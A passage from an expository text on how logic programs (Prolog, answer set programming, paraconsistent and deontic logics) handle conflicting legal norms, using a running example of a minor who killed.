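forbidden(punish(X)) :- minor(X).
```

The queries `obligatory(punish(kim))` and `forbidden(punish(kim))` both return yes. Prolog prints no warning because the program is logically consistent. Statements are inconsistent if they cannot all be true together, but Prolog treats `obligatory` and `forbidden` as unrelated predicates, and nothing in this program prevents an action from being both.

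The same goes for every program in pure Prolog, which has only facts and "if" rules, without "not" or any commands that control the search. Each rule concludes one positive statement, so the program can never derive that something is false. Paulson and Smith state in *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions* that any set of such rules is consistent. If every statement the program can express is taken as true, all the facts hold, and so do all the rules, because no rule has true conditions and a false conclusion. Any assignment of truth values in which all the facts and rules hold is called a model.

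The model we want is the least model, which contains only what follows from the program. A model that makes everything true is useless because it would make every killer a minor. To build the least model, we start with the facts, add the conclusion of every rule whose conditions we already have, and repeat until nothing new appears. For Kim's program, this gives four statements: Kim killed, Kim is a minor, punishing Kim is obligatory, and punishing Kim is forbidden.

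Negation as failure complicates the theory, and *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) notes that programs with it need not have a unique smallest model. But it appears only in the conditions of a rule, so the conclusions stay positive. When Prolog answers no, it has only failed to find a proof, and Paulson and Smith point out that this tells the user less than a yes. When two norms conflict, Prolog proves both conclusions and answers yes to each query.

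The programmer can supply the missing connection with one more rule:

```
conflict(A) :- obligatory(A), forbidden(A).
```

The query `conflict(A)` now returns `punish(kim)`. The check is well worth adding, but Prolog works backwards from queries, so it finds the conflict only if somebody runs this one. A user who asks whether the court must punish Kim still gets a yes. If the user then asks for an explanation, the proof lists the homicide rule and the fact that Kim killed. This explanation is correct, but it makes the conflict harder to notice because it leaves out the rule about minors, which played no part in the derivation.

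### How rule order and the cut pick a winner

Software that has to act on the answer needs a single verdict, so a programmer might write this instead:

```
verdict(X, punish) :- killed(X).
verdict(X, spare) :- minor(X).
```

Given the query `verdict(kim, V)`, Prolog tries the rules from the top and returns `punish`. A user at a terminal can ask for another answer and will get `spare`. But if other software calls the program and takes only the first answer, whether the court punishes Kim depends on the order of the two rules. Someone tidying the file could accidentally swap the rules and change the outcome without changing what the program can derive.

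Programmers often remove unwanted second answers with the cut, a command written as an exclamation mark. Once Prolog passes a cut, it commits to that rule and ignores later rules for the same query.

```
verdict(X, punish) :- killed(X), !.
verdict(X, spare) :- minor(X).
```

Now `verdict(kim, V)` returns only `punish`. The cut gives the homicide statute priority over the protection of minors, but the program contains no explicit statement of that priority or reason for it.

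Even this priority is unreliable. If the user asks `verdict(kim, spare)`, the head of the first rule doesn't match the query, so Prolog never reaches the cut. It tries the second rule, and the query succeeds. The query `verdict(kim, punish)` also succeeds. The program therefore returns one verdict for a query that leaves the verdict open, but accepts both when each is queried separately. *The Difficulties of Learning Logic Programs with Cut* describes the same effect in a list-processing program, where a cut does nothing because the output given in the query doesn't match the head of its rule.

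*A Logical Programming Language as an Instrument for Specifying and Verifying Dynamic Memory* (2021) calls a cut green if it does not risk dropping correct solutions, and red if it does. Nobody can tell from the code whether this cut is green or red, because that depends on whether the law really requires the court to punish Kim.

### The same law in answer set programming

Moving to answer set programming (ASP) does not by itself reveal the conflict. An ASP solver accepts Kim's original program unchanged and returns one answer set, in which punishing Kim is both obligatory and forbidden. The solver reports a problem only if the programmer adds a constraint such as `:- obligatory(A), forbidden(A)`, which rules out that answer set. Because both rules still fire, the program has no other answer set, and the solver reports that it is unsatisfiable.

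Wright therefore tries encodings that use explicit negation and let one rule override another. The table shows the simplest version first, then three of these encodings, with longer names. Each program also contains the facts `killer` and `minor`.

| Rules | What the solver returns |
|---|---|
| `punish :- killer` and `-punish :- minor` | no consistent answer set |
| `punish :- killer, not minor` and `-punish :- minor, not killer` | one answer set, with only the two facts |
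| `punish :- killer, not -punish` and `-punish :- minor, not punish` | two answer sets, one with `punish` and one with `-punish` |
| `punish :- killer, not q1` and `-punish :- minor, not q2` | no answer set |

The encoding in the second row is the worrying one. A court could reach a verdict in Kim's case by limiting the homicide statute to adults, or by limiting the protection of minors to those who have not killed. This program does both at once, so each rule gives way to the other and nothing follows about punishment. The solver still finds the program consistent, and what happens next depends on how other software treats the missing answer.

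In the third row, each rule applies unless the opposite conclusion holds. Wright prefers this approach because it shows both defensible rulings and leaves someone to choose between them. But a user can easily miss one of the rulings, because clingo, the solver Wright uses, stops at the first answer set it finds unless asked for more. The only hint that there may be others is a small plus sign after the count. A user who accepts only what holds in every answer set is left with the two facts again.

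The names `q1` and `q2` in the last row stand for qualifications that a court might later attach to each rule. No rule establishes either qualification yet, so both statutes apply in full and conflict. Wright adds rules that make a qualification hold whenever the program does not derive the conclusion that the qualification would block. The repaired program has three answer sets: one qualifies the homicide rule, one qualifies the rule about minors, and one qualifies both. A further constraint requires a ruling, which removes the answer set that qualifies both.

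`-punish` is ambiguous. Wright first writes the rule about minors as a duty not to punish, and later as the absence of a duty to punish. These are different laws, because a court that merely has no duty to punish Kim may still do so. The encoding does not distinguish the two readings, so its author has to decide which one the statute means.

### Forms of inconsistency in a logic program

A program can lack an answer set for several reasons. The most obvious is a contradiction, in which the rules derive both a statement and its explicit negation. Under Gelfond and Lifschitz's 1991 definition, the simplest version of Kim's program does have an answer set, but that set contains every statement the program can express along with its negation, following the classical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (2020) describes the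 usual modern treatment, in which a built-in constraint forbids an answer set from containing both a statement and its negation, so the program has no answer set. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner (2022), in *On Establishing Robust Consistency in Answer Set Programs*, count either result as inconsistency.

A program can also violate a constraint its author wrote even when no two norms conflict. Suppose the law gives every suspect a trial within a day, and the courthouse has room for ten trials a day. If the program includes that limit as a constraint, it has no answer set on a day when eleven suspects arrive.

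A rule that depends on its own failure is harder to spot, particularly when the dependence runs through several rules. Suppose three courts share responsibility for cases like Kim's, and each hears the case unless the next one does:

```
hears(youth_court) :- not hears(criminal_court).
hears(criminal_court) :- not hears(family_court).
hears(family_court) :- not hears(youth_court).
```

If the youth court hears the case, the family court doesn't. But then the criminal court does, so the youth court had no reason to. The other starting points fail in the same way, so the program has no answer set. With only two courts there would be two answer sets, one for each court, as with the two doctors who could file the measles report. The outcome depends on whether the number of "nots" around the circle is odd. *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* states that a program without such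 an odd loop always has an answer set, provided that constraints count as odd loops too.

Odd loops are not always mistakes. If another statute sends Kim to the youth court whatever the other courts do, the program has an answer set again, in which both the youth court and the criminal court hear the case. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018), a survey of methods for explaining solver results, criticises one debugging tool for reporting every odd loop as a fault. But a loop that does cause trouble affects the whole program, so three careless lines about courts can stop the solver from answering a question about taxes. *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (2018) describes odd loops as placing global constraints on what a model can contain.

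Researchers use different names for these failures. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) uses "incoherent" for a program that makes p true unless q is true, and also states that p is false. That program has no answer set, for the same reason as the last encoding in the table. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner would call it contradictory, because the conflict is between a statement and its explicit negation, and they reserve "incoherent" for cases like the three courts. They take their distinctions from *Characterising and Explaining Inconsistency in Logic Programs* (2015), in which Schulz, Satoh and Toni classify inconsistencies by whether they arise from explicit negation, negation as failure or the two together. Sorting by cause is more useful to someone repairing a rule base, since the solver reports the same result whatever the cause.

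None of this helps with a conflict that the program has no means of expressing. Suppose the second statute forbids courts to imprison minors and says nothing about other punishments. The program derives `obligatory(punish(kim))` and `forbidden(imprison(kim))`. The constraint against actions that are both obligatory and forbidden finds nothing, because these are two different actions. If prison is the only punishment for homicide, however, the court cannot obey both statutes. The solver can detect this only after someone adds that fact about the domain:

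```
obligatory(imprison(X)) :- obligatory(punish(X)).
```

### Direct and indirect conflicts

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) calls a conflict direct if comparing the norms is enough to find it, and indirect if finding it also requires knowledge of the domain. For example, an obligation to do p conflicts directly with a prohibition on p, while an obligation to do q conflicts indirectly with that prohibition if doing q involves doing p.

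Norms that seem unrelated can conflict indirectly. *Indirect Normative Conflict*, by da Silva, Braga and Zahn, gives an example in which one norm obliges attendees to keep silent during talks and another allows students to ask questions during classes. The norms concern different people, events and actions. They conflict once we add that students are attendees, that a class is a talk, and that nobody can ask a question while keeping silent.

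Whether a ban conflicts with another norm can depend on which of them covers the more general action. For an aircraft, flying and taxiing are both ways of moving. A ban on moving conflicts with permission to taxi, but an obligation to move does not conflict with a ban on taxiing, because the aircraft can still fly. Under the rules that da Silva and colleagues give, an obligation to move causes a conflict only if every way of moving is prohibited. A program that checks for indirect conflicts therefore needs a complete list of the ways to perform an action, which is rarely available in real domains.

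### When does one norm conflict with another?

So far we have treated the two statutes as conflicting because the court cannot obey both. Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, calls this the impossibility-of-joint-compliance test and reports that most philosophers relied on it. To apply it, we write an obedience statement for each norm, which says what would be true if someone obeyed it. In Kim's case, the statements are "the court punishes Kim" and "the court does not punish Kim". They cannot both be true, so the norms conflict.

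The test also covers duties that clash only because of the circumstances. Hill cites a 1939 English case about a Liverpool bus driver who had to drive carefully and keep to a timetable. Hill supposes that the timetable allows an hour and ten minutes for a route that nobody can safely drive in less than an hour and a quarter. The two obedience statements are incompatible only when combined with the state of the roads.

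Permissions cause difficulty because nobody can comply with or violate them, so they have no obedience statements. Wright encodes a rule that forbids murder and another that permits force in self-defence, and applies both to a fatal shooting. Someone under attack who does not shoot breaks neither rule. Santos and colleagues report that Elhag and colleagues, in *On the formal analysis of normative conflicts* (2000), therefore call such a pair a deontic inconsistency and reserve the word "conflict" for a clash between an obligation and a prohibition.

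The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a looser test, under which two norms conflict if nobody can conform to both, and acting on a permission counts as conforming to it. Hill replies that a permission should have two conformity statements, one for using it and one for declining to, and that only the first can conflict with a prohibition. On this view, the rules about murder and self-defence conflict only when someone uses the permission by shooting.

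A simpler reason to treat such a pair as defective is that the two rules make the same shooting both permitted and not permitted, whether or not anyone fires. By the standard definitions, a forbidden action is one that isn't permitted. Holding fire would break no rule, but that is also little use to the person under attack, since the permission exists so that they don't have to hold fire.

Whether a program can conclude that the same action is both permitted and forbidden depends on how its author defined permission. The rule `permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A)` makes this inconsistency impossible, because any prohibition cancels the permission without any warning. With a separate rule that grants permission in self-defence, the program can derive both conclusions.

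Hill's own definition drops compliance altogether. Norms conflict when one interferes with the intended function of another, and this can happen in three ways.

| Kind | What happens | Example from Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Nobody can comply with both norms | One authority ordered the sheriff of Middlesex to hand over the proceeds of a sale, and another ordered him not to |
| Collision | A permission or a legal power defeats the purpose of another norm | Bankruptcy law seemed to let an insolvent company cancel a union contract, while labour law required it to bargain in good faith |
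| Competition | The laws of two jurisdictions contend to govern one case | Virginia let spouses sue each other, but its courts applied the law of the place of the accident, where spouses could not |

Legal powers are neither duties nor permissions, so a rule base that has only obligations, prohibitions and permissions cannot represent a conflict between them. Hill's example is an 1819 dispute in which Congress had the power to create a national bank and Maryland had the power to tax it, possibly out of existence. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeusler and Santos, 2017) applies Hill's scheme to software agents but models only contradictions and the collisions between duties and permissions. Competition between separate systems raises further problems, especially when each agent has its own rules.

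Hill's definition is probably too broad for a programmer. It counts a tax credit for saving energy as conflicting with the deregulation of natural gas, because deregulation is likely to make people use more gas. Both measures can operate for years without forcing anyone to violate either one. A program cannot detect this kind of conflict, since its rules state what people may do but rarely the purpose. A computer can test for conflicts under the narrower definition that Santos and colleagues use, in which fulfilling one norm violates another, although their list of common cases includes permissions, which nobody can violate.

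### Conflicts that wait for the facts

The two statutes in Kim's case are compatible as long as no minor kills anyone. The rule base could pass every test its author thinks of and run correctly for years. In Wright's other example, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. The laws conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. These are situational conflicts, which arise only in some circumstances.

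Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner raise the same concern about medicine, where one set of rules has to work for every patient. A program that doctors have approved and found useful may fail on a rare combination of symptoms, because the conflict between its rules appears only when someone enters those symptoms.

Legal theorists disagree about whether anyone can foresee such conflicts. In *Are in concreto Antinomies Predictable?*, Feis compares the views of two Italian theorists, Pierluigi Chiassoni and Riccardo Guastini, using Guastini's example of two norms: citizens must pay taxes, and unemployed people owe none. Chiassoni would combine the norms' conditions to get the case of an unemployed citizen, and see that the consequences are incompatible. Guastini thinks we notice the conflict only when we apply the norms to an actual person. Feis agrees with Guastini, arguing that textbook examples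 look easy because somebody has already found the conflict in them, and that a lawmaker would have to be nearly omniscient to find the next one.

Chiassoni's method is more practical for norms in a logic program than Feis allows. A computer can test each pair of rules with opposed conclusions to see whether their conditions could hold at the same time. This doesn't require omniscience, because the rules are finite and explicit. In Kim's case, the computer would test whether anyone could be both a killer and a minor, and nothing in the program rules that out.

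Feis's objection is much stronger when the conflict depends on something nobody wrote down. In one of the paper's examples, from the legal theorist Martínez Zorrilla, a buyer owes money for two items and can afford to pay for either but not both. The two duties don't contradict each other, so a program can find the problem only if it contains the buyer's bank balance and the prices, and someone has programmed it to compare them.

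### Where conflicts come from

Conflicting norms often have different authors. Two authorities gave the sheriff of Middlesex his orders, and the agency that put up the stop sign had written neither traffic law. Braga and colleagues add that one agent may play several roles and collect norms from each. A rule base can also gain new authors over time. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner mention medical rule bases that need updating every month, so a new rule may conflict with one whose author left long ago.

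Norms can also conflict when a single careful author writes them all. Wright sees no reason to think that even a thoroughly rational authority could avoid creating obligations that contradict each other in situations it did not foresee. Many of these conflicts arise because a rule lacks an exception. The legislature could have limited the homicide statute to adults, and perhaps would have if anyone had raised the question.

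Sometimes the law does contain the exception, but the programmer missed it because it is in another section or another Act. The program then has a conflict that the law does not. Faulty formalisation can have the same effect. In Chisholm's paradox, for example, a sensible set of sentences about a duty and its breach becomes contradictory when translated into standard deontic logic.

Other conflicts come from values that can require incompatible actions, and better drafting will not remove them. The bus company wanted its drivers to be both safe and punctual. Kant and Constant disagreed about whether to lie to the murderer at the door because honesty and a friend's life both matter. In such cases, adding an exception means deciding which value should give way, and someone has to be entitled to make that decision.

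van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, observe that most formal systems do not model how the different types of conflict interact. They propose a calculus that covers exceptions for specific cases, duties that follow a breach, and true dilemmas, and treats the conflicts themselves as something to reason about. A calculus still needs to be told which type it is dealing with. Kim's program contains the same two rules and two facts whether the legislature forgot an exception, the programmer overlooked one, or the law really does demand both things of the court.

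## What follows from a contradiction once it is in the rules?

In classical logic, everything does. Logicians call this principle explosion, and the proof takes four lines. Suppose two official registers disagree about the age of Kim, the minor who killed someone, and a clerk copies both entries into the rule base:

1. Kim is a minor.
2. Kim is not a minor.
3. Kim is a minor or Ada owes a fine. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is.)
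4. Ada owes a fine. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first half of line 3.)

Ada has nothing to do with Kim's case, and four similar lines would prove that she owes no fine. The rule base now proves every statement and its negation, so its answers are worthless.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits this proof to C. I. Lewis. It also repeats the philosopher Mark Colyvan's example of set theory in its original, naive form, which contains a contradiction and so yields a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a couple of lines, yet no mathematician tried to publish that proof. People who find a contradiction stop and look for the mistake, but nothing in classical logic makes a computer searching for proofs do the same.

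### From two duties to any duty

Kim's original case is slightly different, because "the court must punish Kim" and "the court must not punish Kim" are not contradictory statements. The contradictory of the first is "the court has no duty to punish Kim". To get an explosion from two conflicting duties, we need two further principles of standard deontic logic. Aggregation means that if p is obligatory and q is obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. Inheritance means that if p is obligatory and p logically implies q, then q is obligatory too. Wright gives the derivation, with O for "it is obligatory that":

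1. Op (the court must punish Kim)
2. O¬p (the court must not punish Kim)
3. O(p and ¬p), by aggregation
4. "p and ¬p" implies q, by explosion
5. Oq, by inheritance

Since q can be anything, the rules imply that the court must do everything, including burn down the courthouse, which is called deontic explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a person reasoning this way, adapted from Alan Weir, in which a leader who believes that all war is wrong has to go to war anyway and concludes that she may as well bomb civilians.

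Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted. With that axiom, lines 1 and 2 do contradict each other, and ordinary explosion follows. Removing the axiom doesn't block the five-line derivation above, which never uses it.

The obvious repair is to restrict aggregation. Bas van Fraassen's proposal, discussed by van der Torre and Tan (2003), is to combine two duties only if they are jointly consistent, which blocks line 3. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists two aggregation axioms that Carmo and Jones have used in different versions of their deontic system. The first combines any two duties that hold in the same context, and the second combines them only if someone could fulfil both there. Their system also has an axiom that no duty is impossible to fulfil, so under the first aggregation axiom two directly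 opposed duties cannot both hold in the same context.

On its own, van Fraassen's restriction does not prevent deontic explosion, although Wright counts it among the repairs that do. By inheritance, the duty to punish Kim implies a duty to either punish Kim or burn down the courthouse. That duty is consistent with the duty not to punish Kim, so the restriction allows us to combine them. Fulfilling both requires burning down the courthouse. The same argument yields a duty to do any other act that is compatible with not punishing Kim.

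Two stronger restrictions block this route as well. Under one, we may combine duties only if doing both things is permitted. Burning down the courthouse while sparing Kim is not permitted, since the court has a duty to punish Kim. Under the other, a duty extends to its consequences only if the act itself is permitted. Punishing Kim is forbidden, so nothing further follows from the duty to do it. Wright shows that this second restriction also blocks conclusions the court needs. If punishment always means prison, we can derive that the court must punish Kim but not that it must imprison Kim.

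*Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, by Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, makes the restriction on aggregation depend on the context. It uses an adaptive logic, which applies an inference rule freely until something abnormal turns up, such as a conflict, and then withdraws the conclusions that relied on that rule.

### Four systems with the same contradictory rules

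Here is Kim's case with explicit negation and an unrelated rule about tax:

```
killed(kim).
minor(kim).
resident(ada).

punish(X) :- killed(X).
-punish(X) :- minor(X).
owes_tax(X) :- resident(X).
```

The consequences of a contradiction depend heavily on the system that runs the rules. Prolog has no explicit negation, so in Prolog we rename `-punish` as an ordinary predicate, such as `neg_punish`.

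| System | Punish Kim? | Spare Kim? | Does Ada owe tax? | Is it false that Ada owes tax? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theorem prover | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Prolog | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ASP solver | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set |
| Paraconsistent system | contradictory | contradictory | yes | not derived |

Prolog avoids explosion because it can only apply the rules in the program, and none of them leads from Kim's age to "Kim is a minor or Ada owes a fine". Its rules also work in only one direction, as do the rules of ASP. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler, 2024) illustrates this for ASP with a passage from Gelfond and Lifschitz. Given `-p` and the rule `p :- -q`, q follows in classical logic, because if q were false then p would be true. It does not follow in ASP, where Gelfond and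 Lifschitz read a rule only as a licence to infer its head from its body.

An ASP solver still fails to give the tax result, because the built-in constraint against contradictions leaves the whole program without an answer set. Under Gelfond and Lifschitz's original convention, a contradictory program had a single answer set containing every statement and its negation, which in effect restored explosion by definition. Having no answer set, as in the modern convention, signals the contradiction more clearly but is no more useful to Ada.

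Explosion also remains possible under the modern definitions. Eiter and colleagues call a statement a cautious consequence if it is true in every answer set, and a brave consequence if it is true in at least one. When a program has no answer sets, every statement is a cautious consequence and none is a brave consequence. Software that tests for a cautious consequence by looking for an answer set in which the statement isn't true will find none, so it will report that Ada owes tax, that she doesn't, and that any other statement it tests is true. To avoid this, it has to check first that the program has an answer set.

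#### Getting answers from the undamaged part

Marple and Gupta (2014), in *Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, consider it a serious obstacle to wider use of ASP that one minor inconsistency can make a whole knowledge base unusable. This happens, they say, because ASP lacks a property called relevance, so the truth of a statement can depend on rules that have no connection with it.

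Marple and Gupta's system starts from a query, as Prolog does, and builds only as much of an answer set as the query needs. It sorts the program's consistency checks into groups that have no statements in common and runs only the groups relevant to the query. A query about Ada's tax doesn't run the check on Kim's punishment, so it succeeds. A query about punishing Kim runs that check and fails, as does a query about sparing Kim. They prove that if the program has an answer set, a query succeeds only when the result is part of one.

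How many queries still succeed depends on how the rules are connected. Overlapping groups merge, so a single constraint that mentions both taxes and punishments, such as a limit on public spending, would put Ada's tax and Kim's punishment in the same group. Ada's query would then fail too.

Self-defeating rules such as `files(chen) :- not files(chen)` need a different remedy, since they don't derive a statement and its negation. Sakama and Inoue proposed one in 1995, and *On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets* (2017) describes its aim as keeping a system responsive when it has no answer set. The method returns a program's ordinary answer sets if there are any, and a substitute otherwise. *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources* (2019) describes a later refinement that, among other properties, leaves as few statements undefined as possible. Here, only the statement that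 Chen files would be undefined, and the rest of the clinic's program would still work. The 2017 paper reports no known efficient algorithm for computing these substitutes and describes implementations of several candidates.

### Four truth values

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply every statement. Howard Blair and V. S. Subrahmanian brought the idea to logic programming in 1987. They allowed negated statements in both the head and the body of a rule, and defined a meaning for programs whose rules contradict each other. Their work was intended for very large knowledge bases, where inconsistent information is common.

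The usual starting point is Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, which treats evidence for a statement separately from evidence against it. If we add the fact `-resident(ben)` to the program above, it has an example of each value:

| Does the program derive the statement? | Does it derive the negation? | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | Ada is a resident |
| no | yes | false | Ben is a resident |
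| yes | yes | both | the court punishes Kim |
| no | no | unknown | Ada is a minor |

In this table, the value "both" can simply mean that the rule base has produced two incompatible answers. Some philosophers believe that a contradiction could be true of the world, but using the table doesn't require that belief.

An ASP programmer can get these values with very little work. *Argumentative Characterizations of (Extended) Disjunctive Logic Programs* (2023) describes the standard method of treating a negated statement as an oddly written positive one. ASP solvers do this too and then add the constraint against contradictions. If the programmer uses a name like `neg_punish`, the solver doesn't add the constraint, and one more rule can flag the contradiction:

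```
contradictory(punish(X)) :- punish(X), neg_punish(X).
```

Researchers have extended the scheme in several directions. *Logical Foundations and Complexity of 4QL, a Query Language with Unrestricted Negation* (2010) uses four values in a database language with explicit negation but no negation as failure. *Paraconsistent Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2026) replaces the yes and no in the first two columns with degrees, so a statement could be largely true and slightly false at once. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) works with linked data on the web, where a rule records that two statements contradict each other. For example, the system records a contradiction between the statements that John pays in cash and that he pays by card, because one of its rules assumes that two payments are the same if their recorded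 details differ only in the means of payment.

A contradiction can still affect other conclusions without showing up in them. Suppose we add `imprison(X) :- punish(X)`. The program derives that the court imprisons Kim and derives nothing against it, so by the table this statement is simply true, even though its only support, `punish(kim)`, has the value "both". Software that looks up `imprison(kim)` and checks for a contradiction will find none. To prevent this, the system has to track which conclusions rest on contradictory ones, as some of the more elaborate semantics do.

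### The price of confinement

Lewis's proof relies on disjunctive syllogism, the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B. A paraconsistent logic that keeps the step from A to "A or B" has to give up disjunctive syllogism. Under the four values, if "Kim is a minor" has the value "both", then lines 1, 2 and 3 of the proof are all at least true, but "Ada owes a fine" can still be plainly false, so the inference fails.

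Wright gives an example of a plainly good argument whose conclusion most paraconsistent deontic logics can't derive. Smith ought to fight in the war or do alternative service, and Smith ought not to fight. Therefore, Smith ought to do alternative service.

A two-line ASP program shows the trade-off. Suppose it describes what Smith does if he does everything he ought to:

```
fight | serve.
-fight.
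```

The first line means that at least one of the two holds. There are two candidate answer sets, one in which Smith fights and does not fight, and one in which he does alternative service and does not fight. The built-in constraint, which also leaves Kim's program with no answer set, removes the first candidate, so alternative service follows. If we rename `-fight` to escape the constraint, both candidates remain and alternative service no longer follows.

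Deontic explosion is hard to block cleanly because Smith's argument has the same form as the one concluding that the court must burn down the courthouse. In both, someone has a duty to do one of two things and a duty not to do the first. But the law itself gives Smith the choice, whereas "punish Kim or burn down the courthouse" came from the duty to punish Kim, which was already in dispute. A logic whose rules depend only on form has to accept both arguments or reject both.

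According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical reasoning is fine for paying taxes or solving murder mysteries, where the information is consistent. An adaptive logic can therefore reasonably answer this objection by allowing disjunctive syllogism until it meets a contradiction about the statement in question. Smith's case has no rule that he must fight, so there is no contradiction about fighting and his conclusion follows. Ordinary Prolog rules lose even less, because they have no "or" in their heads and never supported disjunctive syllogism.

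### Reasoning from consistent parts

One can also keep all of classical logic and apply it only to premises that are consistent with one another. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a version of this idea in 1948. He wanted to draw conclusions from what people say in a disagreement without merging their claims into one contradictory statement.

For a rule base, Wright keeps the facts fixed and looks for sets of rules that are consistent with them. Such a set is maximal if adding any of the rules left out would create a contradiction. The program with Kim and Ada has two maximal consistent subsets:

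- the homicide rule and the tax rule;
- the rule about minors and the tax rule.

The tax rule conflicts with nothing, so it is in both maximal subsets. Disjunctive syllogism works as usual inside each subset, and Lewis's proof can't start because neither subset contains a contradiction. But the method assumes that the facts are consistent. If two registers give different ages for Kim, no set of rules is consistent with the facts, and the programmer has to allow the disputed entries to be dropped too.

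In sceptical reasoning, a conclusion must follow from every maximal consistent subset. It follows that Ada owes tax, but nothing follows about whether the court should punish Kim. In credulous reasoning, a conclusion usually has to follow from at least one such subset, much as *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) defines it for default rules. "Punish Kim" and "do not punish Kim" are then both credulous conclusions, though no single subset supports both. A credulous reasoner asked one question at a time would therefore give the same answers as Prolog.

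Wright uses "credulous" more narrowly, to mean that the system must select one subset and accept everything that follows from it. If it selects the subset with the homicide rule, the court must punish Kim and, if punishment means prison, must imprison Kim. Neither duty follows from the other subset. The ASP encoding described earlier lists these two options as its two answer sets.

Wright prefers this to scepticism because a court has to rule. That makes sense for a judge, though the subsets give no reason to choose either ruling. For a program that advises a judge, the sceptical answer seems safer because it doesn't present a disputed ruling as settled. It is less safe in a machine that acts by itself. If the machine punishes only when it can derive a duty to punish, then "no conclusion" means that Kim goes free without anyone having decided it.

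Sceptical reasoning can also, oddly, accept a conclusion that the two subsets support for incompatible reasons. Suppose one further rule requires a written judgment when the court punishes, and another requires one when it doesn't. A duty to write a judgment then follows from both subsets, so a sceptic accepts it. Wright mentions a stricter, "ideally" sceptical kind of reasoning that also considers the paths of support. It would reject the duty because the two subsets reach it by different paths.

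Eiter and colleagues point out another oddity, which affects cautious reasoning in ASP. Saving a conclusion as a fact can change the other conclusions. Their example works for courts:

```
hears(youth_court) :- not hears(criminal_court).
hears(criminal_court) :- not hears(youth_court).
notice :- hears(youth_court).
notice :- not notice.
```

The last rule works as a constraint that some other rule must produce a notice to the parents. Only a hearing in the youth court does that, so the program has one answer set, which contains both that hearing and the notice. If a clerk now adds `notice` as a fact, although the program had already proved it, the constraint is met without the youth court, and there is a second answer set in which the criminal court hears the case instead. It then no longer follows that the youth court hears the case. In classical logic, adding a proved result as a fact never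 changes what follows.

Each independent conflict between two rules doubles the number of maximal consistent subsets, so twenty such conflicts produce more than a million, too many for anyone to look through one by one. Sceptical conclusions also become fewer as conflicts accumulate.

The method also produces ties where people see none. Another of Wright's examples has one rule that birds fly and another that penguins do not. Given a penguin, which is also a bird, there are again two maximal consistent subsets, and a sceptic concludes nothing about whether it flies. Most people would conclude that it doesn't, because the rule about penguins is more specific. Maximal consistent subsets can't reflect this, since all the rules count equally.

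## How do exceptions and priorities decide which rule wins?

People treat the rule that penguins don't fly as an exception to the rule that birds fly. A programmer can write the exception into the rule about birds, or leave both rules as they are and state which one takes priority.

### Writing the exception into the rule

Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) gives a general method for building exceptions into rules. It starts from an integrity constraint, a provision of the form "not both A and C". Someone must first decide whether A or C should give way. If it is A, the programmer replaces every rule "A if B" with "A if B and not C". The program then cannot derive A when C holds, so the constraint is no longer needed.

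Kowalski had worked on the British Nationality Act program and takes his examples from the Act. Section 40 lets the Secretary of State deprive some people of their citizenship. Subsections (1) and (3) give the grounds, roughly fraud in obtaining citizenship and disloyalty. Without the conditions about which citizens they cover, they become:

```
may_deprive(P) :- obtained_by_fraud(P).
may_deprive(P) :- disloyal(P).
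```

Subsection (5) forbids this unless the minister is satisfied that keeping the person as a citizen would not serve the public good. As a constraint, this is `:- may_deprive(P), not satisfied(P)`. Here C is itself negative ("the Secretary of State is not satisfied"), so adding "not C" to a rule means adding that the Secretary of State is satisfied:

```
may_deprive(P) :- obtained_by_fraud(P), satisfied(P).
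may_deprive(P) :- disloyal(P), satisfied(P).
```

Kowalski rejects two simpler translations of subsection (5). If it were an ordinary rule with a negative conclusion, the program could derive both that the power exists and that it doesn't. If it were a rule that the Secretary of State is satisfied whenever someone is deprived of citizenship, the program would infer the minister's state of mind from the deprivation, and nothing would limit the power. Subsections (1) and (3) both begin "Subject to the provisions of this section", which indicates that subsection (5) should override them.

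The method works only if the program has rules that conclude A, and for some provisions it has none. Under section 50(5), a person who is in the country in breach of the immigration laws does not count as "ordinarily resident". The Act only partly defines that term, so the user normally tells the program who is ordinarily resident, and the programmer has no rule to add the exception to. Kowalski's alternative is to add the exception to every rule that has ordinary residence as a condition, but such rules are harder to find in a long statute. Neither approach works for section 44, under which the Secretary of State need not give reasons for discretionary decisions and the courts keep their jurisdiction. No other rule in the Act refers to these matters, so Kowalski proposes keeping the provisions as explicit constraints.

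The rewritten form is also harder to maintain, because if Parliament adds a third ground for deprivation, the programmer has to remember to add the condition about the public good to the new rule. Kowalski accepts that the original form describes the law more naturally and that the rewritten one is easier to run.

### Keeping the exception separate

In *Logic Programs with Exceptions*, Kowalski and Sadri (1991) let programmers write general rules and exceptions separately. An exception is a rule with a negative conclusion, and it overrides any general rule it contradicts. They changed the definition of an answer set to give exceptions this priority, and showed how to translate such programs into ones that use only negation as failure, which Prolog can run.

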